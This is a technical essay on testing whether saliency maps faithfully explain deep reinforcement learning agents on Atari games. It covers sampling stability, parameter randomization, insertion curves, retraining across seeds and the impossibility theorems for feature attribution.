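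Tan and colleagues instead build the weights into the sampling by keeping each superpixel visible with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$ and weighting all samples equally. They prove that this method has the same limit as LIME and converges much faster. But with the default $\sigma$ of 0.25, the probability of hiding a superpixel is about one in nine million. A few thousand samples would almost certainly all be copies of the original image, so the maps would agree because they contain no information. The method needs a larger $\sigma$ to be useful.

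### A protocol for repeated runs

A researcher can check the stability of RISE or LIME on an Atari agent in five steps:

1. Choose about 50 states, well separated in time and with both high and low Q-values.
2. Compute ten maps of each state with different random seeds. At the speeds measured in the benchmark, this takes 13 to 23 minutes per game, depending on the method.
3. Calculate the Spearman correlation for each of the 45 pairs of maps of a state, and average them. Do not apply the sign correction from the randomization test, because a reversed map is a real disagreement here.
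4. Calculate the Jaccard index of the top 5% of pixels (353 of 7,056) for the same pairs. Two maps that share half of these pixels have an index of 0.33, and unrelated maps average about 0.03. For LIME, compare whole superpixels so that random tie-breaking does not lower the overlap.
5. Report the median and the worst tenth of the states, and check whether the unstable states are those with high Q-values.

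The overlap is useful because a user mainly looks at the brightest regions, while the rank correlation also depends on the order of thousands of background pixels. *BayLIME* (2020) uses Kendall's W, which measures the agreement among all the rankings at once. W rescales the average Spearman correlation. Ten unrelated maps have an average W of 0.1, so a small positive value is not evidence of agreement.

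If the maps are unstable, averaging several of them helps. For an average correlation of $r$ between single maps, two averages of $m$ maps each have an expected correlation of

$$\frac{mr}{1+(m-1)r}$$

Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.9 takes nine maps. In the invented example with a mean output of 50, reaching 0.9 would take about 91 maps, or 91,000 masks. Subtracting the mean gives a higher correlation with only 1,000 masks.

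The repeated runs also show how much new random masks alone would lower the similarity in the parameter-randomization test. Reusing the same masks for both networks makes the maps look more alike, because any offset then adds the same pattern of noise to both.

### Scores and explanations after retraining

In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) showed how much training results can vary. They trained agents with three algorithms on five Atari games, using ten random seeds for each combination, and had each agent play 100 games. They used OpenAI Baselines, as Huber and colleagues later did, but left out DQN because it took too long to train. In Space Invaders, the combined scores of one algorithm's agents formed two separate groups. In other cases, score distributions were similar across seeds, and most of the variation was between games played by the same agent. For example,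 A2C agents on Q*bert had a mean score of 2,425, which was among the least common scores.

Models that perform similarly can still have different explanations. In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) trained text classifiers with ten seeds each. A classifier's accuracy usually varied by only one or two percentage points, but on average 40% to 60% of the most important words differed between seeds. The explanations varied whether they came from the network's attention weights, its gradients or LIME. Some of the variation in LIME's explanations is probably sampling error, which would also appear without retraining.

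### Four algorithms, ten seeds each

The most detailed study of retrained Atari agents is *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which Charlotte Beylier and colleagues published in 2025 and revised in 2026. They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. Two of the algorithms, DQN and QR-DQN, learn Q-values from a replay buffer, a store of past experience, and QR-DQN estimates the whole distribution of future rewards. The other two, A2C and PPO, learn a policy directly from recent play. All agents had the same convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 512 units.

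Beylier and colleagues used LRP to compute saliency maps of 50 frames. They added up the saliency within each object, such as the ball or the bricks, rather than comparing maps pixel by pixel, and averaged the results over the frames to get a profile for each agent. Every agent was tested on the same frames, which came from trained and untrained A2C agents, so differences between the profiles could not come from different states. When they chose new frames for each measurement in Breakout, they reached similar conclusions, though the share of saliency on the ball and the bricks differed at some points in the training of DQN and QR-DQN.

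In Breakout, saliency first moved from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle under all four algorithms, before the agents' scores had noticeably improved. It later moved back to the bricks under DQN and QR-DQN, and the bricks ended up with about 60% of the saliency, compared with about 20% under A2C and PPO. Skill alone does not explain this difference, because QR-DQN scored about 400 points, as did A2C and PPO, while DQN scored about 200.

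To compare the variation between seeds with the variation between algorithms, Beylier and colleagues used a test called ANOSIM. It ranks the distances between all pairs of profiles and computes

$$R=\frac{\bar r_{\text{between}}-\bar r_{\text{within}}}{n(n-1)/4}$$

from the average rank of pairs with different algorithms and the average rank of pairs with the same algorithm. The value is about 0 if the algorithm makes no difference and 1 if every pair with the same algorithm is closer than every pair with different ones. With $n=40$ agents per game, $R$ was 0.80 in Pong, 0.88 in Space Invaders, 0.90 in Breakout and 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man. The p-value was 0.01 each time, the lowest possible with the 99 random regroupings they used.

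$R$ can be high even when agents trained with different seeds differ substantially. If DQN agents gave the bricks 50% to 68% of the saliency and A2C agents gave them 10% to 28%, $R$ would be 1 for that object, although two DQN agents could differ by 18 percentage points. Beylier and colleagues show the spread between seeds only as bands in their graphs. Two agents with the same profile may also depend on different bricks, so the pixel-level maps could vary more than the profiles.

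### Do other saliency methods agree?

Beylier and colleagues repeated the analysis with plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the frame) and a version of Noise Sensitivity, using five agents per algorithm. All three methods showed that DQN and QR-DQN strongly favored the bricks, but the amount of saliency on each object varied more between methods. For A2C and PPO, for example, SmoothGrad gave the bricks more saliency than the other methods did. In a custom version of Pong, the three alternatives placed more than 60% of the saliency on the background, far more than LRP did. Beylier and colleagues see this as support for choosing LRP, but concentrating on objects makes a map more plausible without making it more faithful.

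The three alternatives also measured changes in the last hidden layer, not in the output. The perturbation score was

$$S=\tfrac12\lVert\Delta h\rVert^2$$

where $\Delta h$ is the change in that layer. Randomizing the output weights cannot change this score at all, so it would completely fail the first step of the parameter-randomization test. The agreement between the methods is therefore evidence about what the hidden layer responds to, but not about why the agent chooses one action over another.

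### Changing the game to check the profiles

Beylier and colleagues also tested whether the saliency on the bricks matched the agents' behavior. They changed the bricks' color in Breakout and compared the average reward over ten games with the reward in the normal version. DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all their reward at some points during training, while A2C and PPO played about as well as before. Changing the color of the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any algorithm. This test is better evidence than agreement between saliency methods, because the agents play the changed game. It shows that some agents depend on the bricks' color, but not that the bricks account for 60% of any particular decision.

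The size of the replay buffer partly explains the difference between the algorithms. With three agents per setting, larger buffers raised the share of saliency on the bricks from about 25% to 60%. DQN agents with smaller buffers also coped better with the new brick color, but the effect was weaker for QR-DQN. The differences in profiles therefore depend on the training settings as well as the algorithm, and may not hold for the benchmark's DQN agents.

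In the custom Pong game, Beylier and colleagues added a second ball that gave no reward. Most of the A2C agents' saliency was on the rewarded ball, but some was on the other. In 100 trials where they could reach only one ball, the agents mostly went for the rewarded one and sometimes for the other. Swapping the balls' colors did not change these preferences. The agents did respond to the unrewarded ball, so the saliency on it was not just an artifact of the method.

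### Stability and faithfulness

Stability under repetition is necessary for a saliency method to be faithful, but it isn't sufficient. A method that always marked the same corner of the screen would be perfectly stable, whatever the agent had learned. If the maps from two runs have a correlation of $r$ and their errors are independent, a single map can have a correlation of at most $\sqrt r$ with the map that a perfect method would produce. In the invented example, $r=0.09$, so the limit is 0.3. Averaging many runs removes this limit, but the averaged map will still be wrong if the method measures the wrong thing.

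Even a perfect saliency method may produce different maps after retraining, because one Breakout agent may depend on the bricks and another almost entirely on the ball. Identical maps for two such agents would be a reason for suspicion. To check whether a difference comes from the agents or the saliency method, a researcher can make the same change to the game for both agents, such as recoloring the bricks. If only the agent with more saliency on the bricks plays worse, the difference between the maps probably reflects what the two networks learned. If both agents react in the same way to every such change, the saliency method is the more likely cause.

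## Does passing these tests show that a map is faithful to the policy?

No, a map can pass all three kinds of test and still be wrong about a single decision, and none of the tests covers the policy as a whole. The tests are better at ruling methods out, although even a failure isn't always conclusive.

| Test | What a failure suggests | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter randomization | The map depends little on what the network learned, unless intact lower layers or a poor similarity measure explain the result | The map depends on the weights in some way |
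| Insertion curve | The top-ranked pixels do not raise the recorded output quickly with this replacement | They do raise it quickly with this replacement |
| Repeated computation | The map contains a lot of sampling error | The same computation gives nearly the same map |

A map must therefore depend on the policy's weights to be faithful, but that dependence isn't sufficient. A faithful map can also have a low insertion score, since correctly marking a dangerous ghost can reduce the area under the insertion curve.

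### A map that passes randomization but explains nothing

Consider a saliency method with three steps:

1. Run an edge detector on the frame.
2. Compute a code from the network's weights with a hash function, whose result changes completely if any weight changes.
3. Use the code as the random seed for shuffling the pixels of the edge map.

Randomizing the output layer changes the code and therefore the shuffle. The new map contains the same values as the original in unrelated positions, so their Spearman correlation after the sign correction is about 0.01, as it would be for two random maps. Later steps give the same result. The method is also stable, because it returns an identical map every time for the same weights and frame, even though it never runs the network.

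The shuffled map would fail a further check. In a network with ReLUs, we can double all the weights and the bias going into a hidden unit and halve the weights coming out of it. Every Q-value stays the same for every frame, so a faithful map should stay the same too, but the shuffled map changes completely. The five methods in the Atari benchmark pass this check automatically because they use only the network's outputs. However, a version of the shuffled map that computes its code from the current frame's Q-values would also pass.

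The shuffled map looks like noise, so few people would trust it. A more deceptive version could use the code to pick one object on the screen and mark only that object. In a Pac-Man frame with Pac-Man, four ghosts and a score display, randomizing the agent's parameters would leave the same object marked only about one time in six.

An insertion curve would usually catch the shuffled map, which should score about as well as a random one. But in two of the benchmark's four games, a random map beat every real method on the advantage curve that starts from noise, so the shuffled map would probably look like the best method there.

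### A map built to win the insertion test

The second counterexample uses the network but searches directly for a high insertion score. The search divides the frame into 84 blocks of 84 pixels and starts from a black screen. At each step, it tries restoring each remaining block and keeps the one that raises the Q-value most, until the frame is complete. This takes 84 + 83 + … + 1 = 3,570 runs of the network, about twice as many as Occlusion Sensitivity with 2 × 2 patches. The search may miss the best possible order, but the order it finds should score well whatever the agent has learned.

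Such a score may mean little under another replacement, as a small invented network shows. The network multiplies each region's brightness by a weight and adds up the results to get its Q-value. Restoring a region from black adds weight × brightness to the Q-value. Restoring it from noise with an average brightness of 0.5 adds, on average, weight × (brightness − 0.5).

| Region | Brightness | Weight | Gain from black | Average gain from noise |
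|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Wall | 0.4 | 4 | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| Corridor | 0 | −3 | 0 | 1.5 |

With black replacement, the best order is ball, wall, corridor, which has an area of 2.47; random orders average 1.80. With noise, the same order has an area of 2.38, below the random average of 2.55. The best possible map on one test is therefore worse than chance on the other, even though this network does nothing unusual on strange frames. Occlusion Sensitivity with black patches had the same problem in Pac-Man.

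The map in this example is at least a correct answer to a narrow question. With a real network, the search may also exploit the network's mistakes. Suppose the network responds to a fragment of wall on a black screen as it would to a ball about to hit a brick. The search will restore that fragment first, although it has no effect in the complete frame. Randomizing the weights would change the order the search finds, and repeating the search with the same weights would reproduce the original order. The map would therefore pass all three tests while marking the wrong pixels. Requiring a high score under both replacements would make this harder, but a search could target both scores at once.

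### From one decision to a policy

An insertion curve follows the output for one action, so it can look good even when the agent would choose a different action. Suppose that a half-restored frame gives four actions Q-values of 5, 6, 1 and 1, and that the agent chose the first action in the original frame. The first action has an advantage of 1.75 over the mean, so the curve looks good at this point, but the agent would now take the second action.

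The chosen action may also have little effect on the reward. When the ball in Breakout is far from the paddle, the agent can often move either way and still catch it. When it can, a pixel that changes the action doesn't change the reward. In other states, the wrong action can lose a life, but the benchmark's averages weight all states equally.

Beechey and Şimşek distinguish explanations of an agent's behavior (which action it chooses), its outcomes (the return it can expect) and its predictions (its estimate of that return). In these terms, the Q-value curve is about prediction and the advantage curve comes closer to behavior, but neither measures outcomes. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) gives an example in which every state leads to a draw. The expected return is always zero, so no feature contributes to predicting it, but the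 features can still affect the agent's behavior.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) warns that looking at the policy without its consequences for performance can also lead to wrong conclusions about which features matter. It proposes a method called SVERL-P, which measures how much return the agent loses when it has to act without certain features. *BXRL* (2026) gives the policy of an agent that sees only a set of features $C$:

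$$\pi_C(a\mid s)=\sum_{s'}p^{\pi}(s'\mid s_C)\,\pi(a\mid s')$$

The agent follows the average of its normal policy over the states $s'$ it tends to visit that match the current state on the features in $C$. If the ghosts are missing, the agent moves as it does on average when the rest of the screen looks the same as it does now. SVERL-P compares the expected return with and without a feature for every set of the other features and combines the differences into a Shapley value.

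The method needs a separate estimate of the return for every subset of features. An Atari frame has far too many pixels for this, and even six objects have 64 subsets. *BXRL* also notes that the method measures only how useful a feature is for making decisions. A ghost that will catch Pac-Man whatever he does has a large effect on the return, but seeing it doesn't help, so it may get no credit.

People also struggle to infer a policy from maps of single decisions. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four DQN agents trained on Ms. Pac-Man with different rewards. One earned rewards for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and ghosts, and a third for surviving, while the fourth had a reason to lose a life quickly. Given a SARFA map and the four possible goals, 100 participants chose the right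 goal 22.5% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. With a video of the agent's behavior after a similar situation, they were right 53.0% of the time.

This study does not show that the maps were unfaithful. A ghost can matter as much to an agent that avoids it as to one that tries to get caught, so faithful maps of both agents may highlight it. A map shows where the relevant pixels are, but inferring the agent's goal also requires knowing how it uses them.

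### Hiding regions for a whole episode

A more direct test of a policy is to let the agent play entire games with the marked regions hidden. It could work as follows:

1. Compute a saliency map at every step and hide the top 5% of pixels in all four input frames. The game itself continues unchanged.
2. Record how often the agent's action differs from the one it would take with the full frame. In one set of episodes, carry out the full-frame action, so that earlier changes don't affect later states.
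3. In a second set, carry out the action chosen with the hidden pixels and record the total reward.
4. Repeat both with controls of the same size, such as random pixels, the brightest pixels and the original mask shifted to another part of the frame.

The two measures can disagree, as these invented results show:

| Hidden throughout the episode | Actions changed | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| Score display | 15% | 2% |
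| Ghosts | 4% | 70% |
| Random pixels | 3% | 5% |

Hiding the ghosts changes only a few of the agent's choices, but those changes make the agent lose lives. A test that averages over single decisions could still rank the score display as most important, because hiding it changes many choices, even though those changes don't affect the outcome of the game.

At three seconds per map, an episode of 2,000 decisions takes 100 minutes, so 30 episodes would take 50 hours for one method and one game. Hiding whole objects takes less time. If a sample of maps places most of the saliency on the ghosts, a researcher can hide the ghosts in every frame without computing more maps. Either version still shows the agent unfamiliar frames, and the controls only partly correct for this. One changed action can alter the rest of a game, so estimating the reward also takes many episodes.

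Some studies have done parts of this. Helmboldt's deletion test on Breakout measured the agent's performance. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* had agents play complete games with recolored bricks, although the recoloring did not hide the bricks.

*Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) comes closest to the full test, on the board game Connect Four. Each saliency method selects which pieces' colors the player can see, and the player chooses its moves from this partial board. The study compares the methods by their win rates against each other, counting a draw as half a win, and measures how quickly the win rate falls as more information is hidden. The methods fell into two performance groups in the direct matches, and the second experiment confirmed this grouping.

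The player in that study had learned to handle partly hidden boards, which reduces the problem of unfamiliar inputs. But *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* argues that this kind of training limits how many features the experimenter can hide, and some features become important only when many others are missing. Training an existing Atari agent this way would also replace the policy that the map is supposed to explain.

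### Agents and machines with known causes

Another way to check a map is to build a case where the right answer is known. In the hint-pixel experiment of Greydanus and colleagues, agents with useful hints and control agents with random ones learned to imitate a strong agent. After three million frames, all had average rewards at or above human level, and nobody could tell the groups apart by watching them play. The saliency maps clearly distinguished the groups in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders.

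This is good evidence that the maps depend on what an agent has learned. The control agents' frames had similar pixels in the same place, so a method that marks any small bright object would have marked them for both groups. The shuffled edge map would also have failed this test.

However, this experiment is an easy test. The hints were isolated from the rest of the game and contained the whole answer, and Greydanus and colleagues judged the maps by eye. They knew that the hints were useful, but not how much each agent relied on them. Scrambling the hints during play would measure this. Their method, Noise Sensitivity, produces maps that depend little on the weights of the output layer. It could still succeed here because it only had to detect that a region affected the outputs, not which action the region favored.

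The agents also learned by imitation. Huber and colleagues doubt that planted features can easily serve as ground truth for agents trained on rewards, because it is unclear how such features should affect long-term decisions.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested claims that people had drawn from saliency maps. They found 46 such claims in 11 papers, and only three of the claims came with additional experimental evidence. They ran their own experiments in Toybox, a version of Atari games that lets researchers change the game's state as well as its pixels.

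In Breakout, saliency maps strongly marked a tunnel through the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. Moving the bricks changed the strength of the saliency as well as its position. It was weaker when the tunnel was further left and stronger when it was further right. This counts against the claim that the agent aims at tunnels in general, but the maps may still be faithful to an agent that responds to tunnels only in certain places.

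In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the maps often marked the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways, for example by resetting it to zero every few steps, and followed the agent for 1,000 time steps. The agent earned less reward, usually because it died early, while the saliency of the score stayed nearly the same. The maps therefore correctly marked the score as important, but they did not show how changing it would affect the agent's play. Huber and colleagues point out that such experiments can't always distinguish a faulty map from a faulty interpretation of it.

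Maier and colleagues' differentiable Atari console exactly reproduces a reference emulator's memory and screen on 64 games, so explanations of the console can be checked. In Space Invaders, pushing the joystick moves the cannon, but an ordinary gradient from the screen back to the joystick is zero because it passes through a discrete position number. Someone who trusted this gradient would conclude that the joystick has no effect on the screen. For a push to the right, a modified gradient placed all of its weight on the cannon.

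The example shows that a correctly computed gradient can give a wrong explanation, but it concerns only the console. An agent's network would be just as hard to understand if the agent played on that console.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some popular methods cannot reliably show how a model responds to changes in a feature near its current value. The main theorem applies to methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input $x$ and its average output for a baseline, such as a black image:

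$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

An attribution method is linear if, for a model that adds up separate functions of the features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

The theorem also assumes two things. First, the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline has some probability of lying outside the range of changes that the user asks about. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behavior of interest inside this range with piecewise linear behavior outside it. Large enough ReLU networks satisfy the second assumption if the behavior inside the range is also piecewise linear.

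Suppose that a user wants to decide between two possible behaviors from the score alone, for example whether the output rises or falls as a pixel gets brighter. Under these assumptions, any decision rule satisfies

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the worst-case probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the worst-case probability of rejecting the first when the second is true. A coin toss gets 0.5 for both, and no rule can raise one without lowering the other by at least as much.

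Two models with a single feature show why. The feature is the brightness of the ball, currently 0.8, and the baseline is black (0). Both models output 2 at the current brightness and 0 for black. As brightness goes from 0.6 to 1, model A's output stays at 2, while model B's rises from 1 to 3. Completeness requires a score of 2 − 0 = 2 for both models, although small changes from the current brightness affect only model B's output.

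The theorem concerns what the score can guarantee across all models in the class, so it does not show that a particular DQN behaves like one of the counterexamples. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on ordinary classifiers for three image datasets. Integrated Gradients, SHAP, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME all performed close to random guessing. But these experiments changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range, a much smaller change than removing a ghost.

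The theorem does not cover the five methods in the Atari benchmark, because none of them is complete in general. Bilodeau and colleagues say there is still no mathematical account of when perturbation methods such as RISE are reliable. The theorem matters more for Integrated Gradients and the two SHAP methods that did well in *XRL-Bench*. Their good scores after setting pixels to zero don't guarantee that their maps predict the effect of a small change.

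Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that running the model on enough altered inputs will answer a precisely defined question, provided the output can change only at a limited rate. One such question is whether changing a feature by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. If the output can change by no more than the feature does, then by their formula five random trials on one pixel detect such an effect 92% of the time when it exists, with no false alarms. For ten pixels that can change together, detecting it more than 90% of the time takes about 20,000 trials, or roughly half a minute at the speed of the benchmark's Occlusion Sensitivity. The number of trials grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this doesn't work for unrestricted changes to a whole frame.

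### What the tests are still good for

The tests are still useful. The randomization test revealed a fault in Noise Sensitivity that the hint-pixel experiment had not. The tests also need no participants, so researchers can discard poor methods before they spend money on a user study.

A high insertion score is also better evidence when the test matches the user's question, which supports Huber and colleagues' advice to choose the question first. If someone wants to know which visible objects are enough to produce the agent's high estimate of a Pac-Man state, a poor score on the noise curve is only weak evidence against the map. Questions about the policy as a whole need a different test, because a single-frame score doesn't measure lost reward, whatever color or formula is used.

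The user can often test a specific claim directly instead of relying on a general score. To find out whether a ghost made Pac-Man turn left, they can erase the ghost from all four input frames and run the network once, or remove it from the game itself in a tool like Toybox. With ten objects on the screen, there are only 55 ways to erase one or two of them, so the user could try them all. A saliency map helps most when the cause is something nobody would have thought to erase, such as the score display in Amidar.
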